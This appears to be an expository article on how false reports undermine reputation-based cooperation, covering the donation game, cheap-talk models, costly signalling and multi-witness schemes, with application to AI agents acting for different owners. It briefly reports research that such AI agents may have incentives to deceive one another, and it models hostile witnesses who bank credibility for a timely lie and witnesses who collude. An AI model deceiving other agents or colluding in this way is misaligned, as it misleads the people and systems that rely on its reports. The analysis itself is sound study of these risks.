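# False reports in reputation systems: cheap talk, witness reliability and cooperation among AI agents

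## How reputation supports cooperation, and where false reports enter

A reputation system gathers reports about how agents have behaved and makes them available to others who must decide whether to deal with those agents. Examples include ratings on eBay and Amazon, and village gossip about who repays loans. Reputation lets strangers cooperate, because anyone who cheats one partner can expect the next one to hear about it. But whoever tells the next partner may be lying. A false reporter often loses nothing by lying and sometimes gains. Biologists, economists and game theorists have studied this problem for decades, and artificial intelligence researchers now study it too, since software agents deal with one another on behalf of different owners.

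It helps to distinguish three roles, as *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does in its study of gossip among agents that run on large language models. The actor is the agent whose behaviour is at issue. The witness reports on the actor. The audience is everyone who did not see the behaviour and has to decide from reports how to treat the actor. "Witness" here includes reviewers, gossips and customers who leave ratings, as well as anyone who saw nothing and made the story up.

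### The donation game

Most of the theory uses a simple model called the donation game. Two agents meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or it can refuse. Giving counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. If b = 3 and c = 1, a group whose members all give does much better than a group whose members all refuse, but in any single meeting the donor saves 1 by refusing.

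When the same two agents meet repeatedly, one that receives help can later return it or withhold it. This is direct reciprocity, and it fails in a large population where partners rarely meet twice. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have a record of helping others. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, describe it as "I help you and somebody else helps me". *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that the two also differ in memory, since direct reciprocity needs each agent to remember its own partners, while indirect reciprocity draws on the collective memory of a group.

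Nowak and Sigmund (1998) introduced the model that launched much of this research in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Every agent has a score that starts at zero, rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each agent also has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score reaches it. In one simulation of 100 agents, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, agents took part in an average of 2.5 meetings per generation and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, every agent had a threshold of zero. When the simulation allowed occasional mutations, indiscriminate helpers gradually spread among the selective ones, defectors exploited them, and selective helpers then drove the defectors out again.

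Nowak and Sigmund used a simplified version of the model to show that cooperation requires the probability of knowing a partner's score to exceed c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. This condition has become a standard reference point. If the cost is a third of the benefit, agents must know their partner's score more than a third of the time. The model assumes that the scores are always correct. Nowak and Sigmund noted that deception and manipulation probably affect indirect reciprocity, but they set both aside to study the basic mechanism.

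Somebody has to supply those scores. Zhu and colleagues proved that if only the donor and the recipient see the donor's choice, and the two will not meet again, universal defection is the only equilibrium, even if the game goes on forever. The choice has no effect on the donor's future, so every donor does better by defecting and saving c. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium if each recipient broadcasts a truthful message about what the donor did, donors help only recipients whom nobody has reported for defecting, and agents value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. A donor who refuses to help then saves c today but loses b at its next turn as recipient, and at every such turn after that.

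The proof requires a game with no known last round, because everyone would defect in that round, hence in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Even with gossip, universal defection remains an equilibrium, for instance when recipients all lie or donors ignore what they hear. The proof therefore shows that reports can support cooperation but doesn't guarantee that they will. It also assumes that a free, unverifiable message can be informative.

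### How reports mislead, and why

A false accusation presents a cooperator as a defector, and false praise does the reverse. A witness can also invent an encounter and rate an agent it has never met. These are false reports because the witness knows they are untrue. An honest witness can make the same report by mistake, for example by taking a late payment for a missing one or confusing two agents with similar names. The audience usually cannot tell a false report from a mistaken one.

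Silence can do damage similar to that of a false report. An audience that assumes good behavior when it hears no complaints will keep helping a defector whose victims stay quiet. Victims may have good reasons not to report. Reporting takes time, and Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, a review of research on gossip, that being known as a gossip has drawbacks.

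An accurate report can also mislead by leaving something out. Under image scoring, a donor loses a point for refusing to help, whether the recipient is a notorious defector or a consistent cooperator. Many later models distinguish between these cases. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe a much-studied family of eight social norms under which a donor in good standing may refuse to help a recipient in bad standing and keep its good standing. For such a norm to work, the audience needs to know who the recipient was as well as what the donor did. A hostile witness may truthfully report the refusal but omit that the recipient was in bad standing.

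The most obvious reason for a witness to lie is rivalry. If two agents compete for the same partners, one gains when the other's reputation suffers. Giardini and colleagues list rivalry and self-promotion as motives, and add that some people exaggerate a third party's generosity to get that person better treatment. Witnesses may also give false praise out of friendship or because they have agreed to praise each other. One of Zhu and colleagues' tests includes two agents that always defect, praise each other and accuse everyone else. An agent that has lost business because of a bad report may retaliate with its own, true or not, and witnesses who expect this may stay silent. Some witnesses lie for payment, as sellers of fake reviews do. A defector may lie to hide its own conduct, either by reporting falsely on itself or by accusing its victim first so that the victim's complaint looks like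 retaliation.

This last case shows why an agent's honesty should not be inferred from its generosity. An agent's reliability as a witness, meaning how far others can believe its reports, is separate from how it behaves as a partner. An agent might give every time its turn comes and still lie for a friend, while another that never gives might report with perfect accuracy because it has no stake in the people it reports on. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, observe that in a society which runs its own reputation system the same individual is sometimes a player and sometimes an observer. Using one score per agent for both roles would conflate its behavior as a partner with its reliability as a witness.

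That shortcut has two bad consequences. An agent can earn a good score through a run of small favours and then use the credibility to make a false accusation that matters. And when an agent is falsely accused, its audience stops believing it, even though it is best placed to contradict the lie. Giardini and colleagues identify two main advances the field needs. One is to evaluate the source of a report separately from its target, and the other is to find out how much dishonesty, and of what kind, a reputation system can tolerate before it breaks down.

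### How accurate do reports have to be?

The following example is only an illustration and is simpler than the published models. Suppose that every member of a large group gives once and receives once per round, always with new partners. The detection rate q is the probability that witnesses report an actor who defected as a defector and the audience treats it as one. The false accusation rate f is the probability that the same thing happens to an actor who cooperated. False praise and silence about defections lower q, and false accusations raise f. Invented encounters and honest errors can lower q or raise f.

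The group permanently expels anyone it believes is a defector, and a newcomer with a clean record takes their place. Agents discount future payoffs by a factor d between 0 and 1, so a payoff in the next round is worth d times the same payoff now. A patient agent has a d close to 1.

Write V for what membership is worth to an agent that always gives. It earns b − c this round and keeps its place with probability 1 − f. Therefore

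V = (b − c) + d(1 − f)V, or V = (b − c) / (1 − d(1 − f)).

Suppose this agent refuses once. It saves c today, and its chance of expulsion goes up from f to q. Cooperating pays if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

c ≤ d(q − f)V.

Putting in the value of V and rearranging gives

c ≤ d[(1 − f)c + (q − f)(b − c)].

When reports are honest and accurate, q is 1 and f is 0, so the condition simplifies to d ≥ c/b, the same threshold Zhu and colleagues found for truthful gossip. For b = 3 and c = 1, less reliable witnesses change the threshold as follows.

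| Detection rate q | False accusation rate f | Smallest d at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | none below 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

False accusations do more harm than missed defections. Missing a fifth of all defections raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.38, while falsely accusing a fifth of all cooperators raises it to 0.42. False accusations narrow the difference between how the group treats cooperators and defectors. They also shorten the time an honest member can expect to stay, so the member has less to lose by cheating.

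For very patient agents there is a quicker way to see the limit. An agent that always gives lasts 1/f rounds on average and earns b − c in each. An agent that always refuses lasts 1/q rounds and earns b in each. Giving is the better plan only if (b − c)/f is at least b/q, which is to say

q/f ≥ b/(b − c).

At q = 0.8 and f = 0.2, with b = 3 and c = 1, the giver lasts five rounds on average and collects 10 in all, against 3.75 for the refuser. At q = f = 0.5, both last two rounds on average, and the refuser wins by 6 to 4. The refuser does better however patient the agents are, because the reports no longer depend on what anyone did. Witnesses need to be much more accurate when cooperation is worth less. At b = 3 and c = 1, they need to flag defectors only one and a half times as often as cooperators, but if b falls to 1.25, they need to flag defectors five times as often.

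Permanent expulsion is a harsh assumption that makes weak detection look more effective. Glynatsi and colleagues analysed a more forgiving case, in which an agent in bad standing can recover by helping someone in good standing. For the simplest norms in their family, which judge a donor by its act and the recipient's standing, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit b in the long run. In this report's notation, cooperation is stable if (q − f)b > c. When f = 0, this becomes q > c/b, which has the same form as the 1998 condition on knowing a partner's score. If q = 0.3 and f = 0.1, again with b = 3 and c = 1, agents with a d of about 0.77 or more would still cooperate under permanent expulsion, but a tenth of the honest members would lose their place every round. If agents could repair their standing, they would not cooperate, because (q − f)b would be 0.6, which is less than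 c.

Glynatsi and colleagues allow for some deceit, since one of their error rates covers defectors who pass off a refusal as help. But that rate is fixed, like q and f in the example, and this is probably the most questionable assumption in such calculations. Witnesses with motives will lie when they benefit from it, and about the agents they benefit from lying about. Giardini and colleagues compared simulation studies and concluded that reputation systems can withstand a constant rate of error but are vulnerable to strategic dishonesty. They also found that almost all models and experiments up to that point had assumed honest gossip.

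### Agents with different owners

Cooperative AI studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, and the field has considered reputation from the start. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put up as collateral when it meets a partner only briefly. Dafoe and colleagues expect machine agents to act often for particular people, whose interests will partly conflict. This conflict gives each side some incentive to misrepresent what it knows, and they leave open whether agents will be able to trust one another's messages or detect the dishonest ones.

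*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that AI agents may have an incentive to deceive agents that work for other people. It argues that more capable models won't necessarily prevent breakdowns in bargaining, which come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill, and this seems to apply just as well to witnesses. An agent's owner can also run it remotely and create or delete it with little effort, so other agents have little reason to trust it by default.

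In the worked example, an owner who can replace an expelled agent with a new one that has a clean record never loses V. The right-hand side of the condition drops to roughly zero, and accurate witnesses make no difference. Hammond's team therefore proposes unique identifiers for agents, on which others could build reputation systems, and registries for AI agents are now in use. Identifiers give an agent a reputation to lose, but they also make a false accusation harder to escape, because the victim cannot take a new identity either.

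## Theory: what an unverifiable report can convey

The simplest setting for studying how motives affect reports has one witness, who sends one report and never deals with the audience again. Economists model this as a sender-receiver game, in which the witness knows something about the actor that the audience doesn't. The witness sends a message, the audience decides how to treat the actor, and both sides' payoffs depend on that treatment and on the truth.

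A message is cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such a message can still matter, because the audience acts on it and the result affects the witness. They look for equilibria, in which the witness sends whatever message serves it best given how the audience responds, and the audience responds as well as it can given its beliefs. The audience updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, knowing how this kind of witness reports. It therefore knows how much such witnesses tend to lie, but not whether this one is lying now.

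### A witness who gains either way

Farrell and Rabin use the example of a firm that wants to give able applicants a demanding job and less able ones an undemanding job. If each applicant prefers the job that suits her, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that everyone wants it, every applicant claims high ability, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

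A rival's accusation works the same way. Suppose a fifth of actors have defected, and the witness gains whenever the audience shuns the actor, whatever the actor did. If two messages led to different chances of being shunned, the witness would always send the more damaging one, whether the actor had defected or cooperated. An audience that heard it would therefore still put the chance of a defection at 20%. The only equilibrium is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the audience rightly ignores them. The audience then treats defectors and cooperators identically, so q equals f and no donor has a reason to cooperate.

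Audiences often don't know whether a witness has a stake. Suppose 20% of actors defect, 60% of witnesses report honestly, and the other 40% of witnesses are rivals who accuse everyone. All the defectors are accused, and so are 40% of the cooperators. An accusation then raises the probability of a defection from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 38%. An audience that shuns actors only when guilt is more likely than innocence will ignore every accusation, including the honest ones. It will act on accusations only when rivals make up less than a quarter of witnesses.

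Babbling is always an equilibrium, even when witness and audience want the same thing. If the audience ignores every message, the witness has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if the words are random, the audience is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give a more formal reason to expect informative talk. They study players who use higher messages for higher values and respond to them accordingly. Under a standard technical condition, only one equilibrium survives once players rule out strategies that can never serve them well, and players who keep adjusting to one another also reach it. The mere possibility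 of babbling is therefore a weak objection to gossip among agents with similar interests, and conflicting interests are a much stronger objection.

### Partial agreement

Many witnesses have milder motives than this rival. A witness may want a friend to seem a little more trustworthy than he is, but not so trustworthy that a stranger lends him money he can't repay. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much such a witness can convey.

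Suppose the actor's trustworthiness t is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The witness sees t. The audience chooses a level of trust a, such as the share of an order it pays in advance. The audience loses (a − t)², so it wants a to match t. The witness loses (a − t − β)², so it wants a to exceed t by β, a bias that both sides know. In this example, β = 0.1.

Exact figures cannot be credible here. If the audience took them at face value, a witness who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. An audience that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the witness would report 0.7, and so on without end. Vaguer messages avoid the problem because they make small exaggerations impossible.

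Suppose the witness says only "low" or "high", with the cut at some value x. After "low" the audience knows that t lies between 0 and x, and its best response is the midpoint, x/2. After "high" its best response is (1 + x)/2. A witness who sees exactly x must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal response, x + β, must lie halfway between the audience's two responses:

x + β = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2β.

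With β = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and the audience responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". A witness who sees 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A witness who sees 0.2 would like 0.3, so it prefers 0.15 to 0.65 and truthfully says "low", because "high" would make the audience more trusting than even a friend wants.

A friend's "low" report is more precise than its "high" report, because "low" narrows t to a range 0.3 wide and "high" only to a range 0.7 wide. If the witness is instead a rival who wants the actor judged 0.1 lower, the cut moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the more precise report.

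Smaller biases allow more messages. Indifference at every cut makes each range 4β wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale when

Nw + 2βN(N − 1) = 1.

Since w must be positive, the audience can tell apart at most N messages, where N is the largest integer for which 2βN(N − 1) is less than 1. Every smaller number of messages also gives an equilibrium, down to a single message, which is babbling. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and provides a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

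The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. "Typical error" is the square root of the audience's average squared error.

| Bias β | Most messages the audience can tell apart | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

A bias of 1/4 lowers the cut to zero. Even a witness whose friend is completely untrustworthy is then indifferent between saying "high" and "low", and above 1/4 it strictly prefers "high", so the word no longer distinguishes between actors. Much smaller biases also make reports less informative. In this model, a five-star scale can carry five distinct meanings only if the witness's bias is below 0.025. Even at 0.01, the top message covers every actor from 0.74 upwards.

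The witness suffers from this as well. Its average loss is the audience's average loss plus β², so it would gain if it could commit to telling the exact truth. At β = 0.1, the audience would do better to let the witness choose the level of trust, because the audience would then be wrong by 0.1 each time instead of by a typical 0.18. The economist Wouter Dessein showed that, in this example, the audience does better by handing over the decision than by listening whenever cheap talk can be informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) sets out this result and then qualifies it for cases where lying itself makes the witness worse off.

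### Making a false report expensive

Michael Spence's 1973 model of education is the classic account of costly signalling. Able workers find study easier, so a qualification can identify them even if it teaches them nothing useful. This works as long as the qualification is hard enough for less able workers to get that the higher wage isn't worth it to them.

For a witness, the equivalent might be a detailed account of a transaction, with times, amounts and messages. Suppose being believed is worth 3 units of effort to the witness. If writing the account takes 1 unit for someone who was there and 4 for someone who has to invent it, only real witnesses will write one. If software cuts the effort of inventing one to 2 units, liars will write them too, and the detail will stop being informative.

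A rival that gains 3 from an accusation, whether true or false, is willing to pay a flat reporting fee of 2 in either case, so the fee doesn't stop it from lying. But a fee can work when the truth affects how much the witness wants to be believed. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who found that a sender able to throw away enough money can reveal everything it knows.

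In the friend's case, suppose a witness who claims a trustworthiness of τ gives up 2βτ. Raising the claim slightly above the true value t changes the audience's response in a way that benefits the witness at a rate of 2β. The amount the witness gives up rises at the same rate and cancels this gain, so it does best by reporting t. The audience learns the exact truth, but with β = 0.1 the witness's average loss is 0.11, compared with about 0.04 when it can say "low" or "high" without giving anything up, so a friend would have little reason to choose such a system.

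In Kartik's 2008 model, lying lowers the sender's payoff, rather than sending a message in itself. This loss could come from random audits, the work of falsifying records or a simple dislike of lying, which experiments suggest many people have. The loss grows with the size of the lie. Suppose, in the running example, that a witness who overstates the truth by e loses e².

Almost every witness still exaggerates. A witness who saw 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the audience, expecting this, subtracts 0.1 and arrives at the right answer. A witness who stopped exaggerating alone would do worse, because the audience would take a plain "0.5" to mean 0.4. Near the top of the scale there is no room left to exaggerate, so witnesses who see anything above about 0.86 all make the highest possible claim, and the audience responds to all of them with 0.93.

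This is far more information than cheap talk can convey, and some of it remains even when the bias is large. In Kartik's version of the example, lying costs have an intensity k, which is 1 in the figures above, and reports are informative as long as β is below k + ¼. As k approaches zero, witnesses with a large bias all make the highest claim and the audience learns nothing.

Gullible listeners can have a similar effect. If some listeners take every claim literally, a moderately biased friend of the actor will avoid wild exaggeration, because it would make those listeners trust the actor more than the friend wants. This does not restrain a witness who always wants the actor to get the highest possible rating.

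Usually something outside the conversation has to penalize false reports, such as an auditor who sometimes finds out what happened. Witnesses who will report again also risk their future credibility if they lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) treats this situation as a repeated game. Where witnesses customarily inflate their praise, an audience that doesn't know the custom will overrate everyone, and a new witness who reports plainly will make good actors look mediocre.

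### Showing evidence

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a witness holds a signed record of an actor's past performance, scored from 1 to 5, and wants the audience to think as highly of the actor as possible. If nobody showed a record, the audience would assume the average score of 3, so witnesses for actors with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The audience would then take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so witnesses for actors with a 3 would show their records as well. Witnesses for those with a 2 would follow, and the audience could then infer a score of 1 from silence. Economists call this unravelling. It happens however strongly the witness favours the actor, whereas a strong enough bias makes cheap talk worthless.

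The argument holds only if the audience knows that the witness has a record. If half of all witnesses have none, a witness may be silent because it has nothing to report. In this example, the audience would then rate an actor whose friend stays silent at about 2.6, so friends with a record of 1 or 2 would do better to stay silent.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) combines evidence and cheap talk in one model. What a message proves depends on which senders could have sent it. A message that anybody could have sent proves nothing, and if exactly the same senders could have sent either of two messages, the choice between them is cheap talk. For instance, a signed receipt can show that the witness traded with the actor, which rules out an invented encounter. But anyone with a receipt can add "the goods arrived broken", so that part of the report is still cheap talk. Genuine evidence can also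 be selective, like a report that truthfully describes a refusal but omits the recipient's bad standing.

### Ranking two actors

A witness who knows several actors can sometimes be believed without evidence. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives the example of a professor who exaggerates the ability of all her students. Her praise of any one student may be worthless, but an employer can believe her when she says which of two students is better.

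To see why, suppose two actors' trustworthiness values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the witness has the same bias β towards both. It says only which is the more trustworthy. The audience responds with 2/3 for the one ranked higher and 1/3 for the other. If the better actor's true value is t₁ and the other's is t₂, reversing the ranking raises the witness's loss by

(2/3)(t₁ − t₂).

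Reversing the ranking would help one actor exactly as much as it would harm the other, so the bias cancels out. The witness therefore ranks them truthfully, however large its bias.

When the witness ranks two actors, the audience's typical error is 0.24, compared with 0.29 with no information. The error falls to 0.12 with ten actors and to 0.04 with a hundred. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a complete ranking of independent actors comes arbitrarily close to revealing everything as their number grows. But a ranking doesn't reveal what the actors have in common, so the audience can't learn from a list of a hundred sellers in order of honesty whether the whole market is dishonest.

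Favouritism is a more serious limit. If the witness has a bias of 0.3 towards one actor and none towards the other, it will rank its favourite first unless the other is ahead by more than 0.3. An audience that knows about the favouritism can allow for it, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that comparisons generally still work when the difference in bias is small. They often fail when the difference is large, and a rival comparing its main competitor with a stranger is an extreme case.

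Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, found that experts whose preferences do not depend on the truth can still make credible comparisons. This softens the earlier conclusion about witnesses who gain from an accusation regardless of what happened. A witness who would gain equally from the downfall of either of two competitors has no reason to lie about which is worse.

### Asking more than one witness

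In theory, an audience can learn the whole truth from two well-informed witnesses. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, credit Vijay Krishna and John Morgan with first showing this in 2001. The method depends on how the witnesses' interests differ.

If both witnesses are friends of the actor, the audience can believe the less favourable report. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that this rule works for biases of any size. Suppose the truth is 0.5 and one friend reports it. The other gains nothing by claiming 0.6, since the audience will still believe 0.5, and it loses by claiming 0.4, since the audience will believe that instead. So if one friend tells the truth, the other can do no better than to tell it too.

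When one witness is a friend and the other a rival, the audience has to respond to contradictory reports without rewarding either for lying. Suppose they have opposite biases of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the friend wants a response 0.1 above the truth and the rival wants one 0.1 below it. If the friend reports 0.7 and the rival reports 0.3, the audience can settle on 0.5. The friend then gains nothing by lying if the truth is 0.3, and the rival gains nothing by lying if it is 0.7. With biases of 0.4, no response to these reports works, because any response above 0.3 would reward a lying friend and any below 0.7 would reward a lying rival. Ambrus and Takahashi's general condition implies that, with equal and opposite biases, full revelation is possible on this scale only up to a bias of 1/4.

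Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that the size of the conflict of interest may not matter if the audience needs to know about more than one thing. Ambrus and Takahashi explain his method with a government dividing its budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser wants too much spent on education, and the other wants too much spent on the military. The government lets the second adviser's report determine education spending and the first adviser's report determine military spending, so neither can push its favourite cause. Similarly, an audience could ask a seller's competitor about delivery times rather than the quality of the goods, if the competitor has no stake in delivery times. But the two advisers' reports may add up to more than the whole budget, and healthcare spending cannot be negative. The government then needs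 a response that deters both advisers from lying, and there may not be one if their biases are large.

If three or more witnesses all know the truth, the audience can follow the majority, since no single liar can change it. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (2022) notes that this works whatever the witnesses want, provided each is fully informed.

These results assume that witnesses make no mistakes. If the audience believes the less favourable of two friends' reports, and each friend sees the truth with a small error, either report may be the lower one. Each friend can then raise the audience's response by adding a little to its own report, so both will exaggerate. Ambrus and Lu point out that punishing contradictions also fails, because honest witnesses will now contradict each other.

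Ambrus and Lu devised a scheme that tolerates some mistakes by witnesses. For example, the audience divides a long scale into 100 narrow ranges and labels them 00 to 99 in a scrambled order. One witness reports the first digit and the other reports the second. Neither digit is much use alone, and the labels are arranged so that a false digit leads the audience to a distant range that the liar would like even less than the truth. If each witness nearly always sees the exact truth and only rarely sees something unrelated to it, the audience learns almost everything. But the scale has to be long compared with the witnesses' biases. If every observation is slightly off, witnesses near the edge of a range can't predict each other's digits, and the scheme needs a mediator or a second round of messages. Ambrus and Lu present it mainly as something a decision-maker could propose, and gossips seem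 unlikely to arrive at it unprompted.

A stricter test is whether an equilibrium survives when the audience is unsure what kind of mistakes the witnesses make. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, found that under this test witnesses can reveal only a range containing the truth, much as in the one-witness model, however long the scale is. The audience still benefits from consulting witnesses with small, opposite biases. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, reached a more favourable result for a different problem, in which two witnesses report on several things and the audience is unsure of their biases. Whenever full revelation is possible, it requires only small punishments for small deviations.

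More witnesses do not always help. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, studied experts who have only part of the information. Their biases may be moderate or extreme, and the audience cannot observe which. An audience sufficiently worried about extreme bias may do better with one expert than with two. In *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025), the audience cannot fully learn the truth even from an unlimited number of senders.

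Collusion defeats the rule for two friends even when neither makes mistakes. If the truth is 0.5 and both agree to report 0.6, the less favourable report is also 0.6, and both get what they want. Three colluding witnesses can take over a majority vote in the same way. *Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that, under fairly general conditions, an audience can get the full truth from colluding experts only if no other outcome would suit some of them better without making any of them worse off. Two friends fail this condition, since both would prefer the audience to trust the actor a little more than it should. A friend and a rival satisfy it, because any move away from the truth hurts one of them, but cheap talk between them reveals everything only if their biases are small. Two friends can reveal everything however biased they are, but only if they don't collude.

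This problem can be eased if witnesses lose something by lying and the audience faces a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to deal with the actor at all. Vaccari, in *Efficient communication in organizations*, compared ways of consulting biased witnesses under these conditions. He found that having witnesses with opposing interests speak in turn is the only simple procedure that gives the audience full information, avoids any losses from lying and withstands collusion. In the 2022 version of his paper, the first witness's report determines how strong a case the second must make to change the audience's mind. This requirement is demanding enough that both tell the truth.

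## Theory: witnesses who want to be believed again

Most witnesses expect to report again, so a lie may damage their credibility later. Whether this keeps them honest depends on how much the audience can learn about a witness from its record.

### What an accusation reveals about the accuser

Suppose again that 20% of actors defect, but that 30% of witnesses, instead of 40%, accuse everyone while the rest report correctly. One accusation then raises the probability of guilt from 0.20 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.45.

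Now suppose the audience learns what the actor did. If the actor defected, an honest witness and a hostile one would both have accused it, so the audience learns nothing about the witness, which is still 30% likely to be hostile. A witness with ten correct accusations and no other reports is therefore no more trustworthy than a newcomer. But a single report about a cooperator shows whether the witness is honest, because an honest witness would report favourably and a hostile one would make a false accusation.

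An audience that always learns the truth would soon expose witnesses who accuse everyone. Each accusation has an 80% chance of being about a cooperator, and so of being false, which means that after three reports fewer than 1% of these hostile witnesses would still be undetected. But a hostile witness who understands this will not accuse everyone.

### Saving credibility for a valuable lie

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an audience that is unsure of its informant's motives. An informant becomes credible by being accurate and useful, and may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive. The hostile informant wants the opposite of what the audience wants, so in a reputation system it would want the audience to trust defectors and shun cooperators. It tells the truth while the stakes are low and lies when one lie is worth more than the credibility it would lose.

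In a simplified example with two reports, actors are equally likely to be defectors or cooperators, and 70% of witnesses are honest. The audience sets its trust in an actor equal to the probability that the actor cooperated. A hostile witness gains the square of the audience's error times the importance of the decision. The truth comes out after the first report, and the audience never again believes a witness it has caught lying.

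The second report is the last, so a hostile witness no longer has a reason to protect its credibility. If the audience thinks the witness is honest with probability p, and p is above one half, the witness lies and gains p². A witness without credibility gains only ¼, because the audience ignores its report and sets its trust at one half. Credibility is therefore worth p² − ¼, or 0.24 when p is 0.7. If the audience fully believes first reports, lying in the first report gains 1. With p at 0.7, a hostile witness is therefore sure to tell the truth in the first report only if the second decision is at least 1/0.24, or about 4.2, times as important as the first.

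| Importance of the second decision relative to the first | Chance that a hostile witness lies in its first report | Probability that a witness is honest, after a true first report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 74% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 79% |
| 4.2 or more | 0% | 70% |

In the middle rows, the hostile witness has to be unpredictable. If it always told the truth in its first report, the audience would believe every first report, and the witness would gain by lying. If it always lied in that report, one true report would prove a witness honest, and the hostile witness would gain more from that proof than from the lie.

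The table also shows a drawback of testing new witnesses on unimportant matters. When the second decision is at least 4.2 times as important as the first, every first report is true, but the audience learns nothing about the witness who sent it, and 30% of second reports are lies. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, distinguishes two benefits of reputation. Hostile witnesses lie less when they have a reputation to protect (the discipline effect), and the audience finds out which witnesses are hostile (the sorting effect). A trial period with very low stakes produces the discipline effect but not the sorting effect.

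In this example, one lie destroys a witness's credibility because honest witnesses never make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to informants whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move asset prices. Honest gurus also make bad predictions, so an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly and they can never be certain that they were deceived.

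For example, suppose honest witnesses are right 90% of the time and hostile ones, who mix lies with truth, are right half the time. One wrong report lowers the probability that a witness is honest from 70% to 32%, and three correct reports bring it back up to 73%. A witness who kept lying at this rate would still lose credibility in the long run, because a wrong report does more damage than a correct one repairs. A hostile witness can do better by changing how often it lies as its credibility changes. In Morris's model, it lies most when its credibility is very high or very low, since one report then changes little, and tells the truth to build credibility when it is in between.

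### Well-meaning witnesses who hold back

Sobel, like Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a well-meaning witness tells the truth. Morris dropped this assumption. His well-meaning adviser shares the decision-maker's interests exactly and wants her good advice to count in future, too. His hostile adviser always pushes in one known direction. One of his examples is a social scientist who is not racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy-maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects.

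The same thing can happen to a witness who has seen a defection. Suppose half of all actors defect, every witness observes correctly 75% of the time, and the audience thinks a witness is 70% likely to be well-meaning. If well-meaning witnesses report what they saw and hostile ones always accuse, Morris's formulas give these results:

- after an accusation that proves correct, the 70% falls to 64%;
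- after an accusation that proves wrong, it falls to 37%;
- after a favourable report, it rises to 100%, even if the report proves wrong.

In the opening example, honest witnesses never erred, so a correct accusation did not harm the witness's reputation. Here, honest witnesses miss a quarter of all defections, while hostile witnesses accuse every defector. Even a correct accusation therefore makes it more likely that the witness is hostile.

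A well-meaning witness who sees a defection must therefore weigh the harm of misleading the audience now against the loss of influence later. With these numbers, it would hide the defection only if the later decision mattered about 21 times as much as the present one. That ratio is large, but a witness with many reports ahead of it might have that much at stake.

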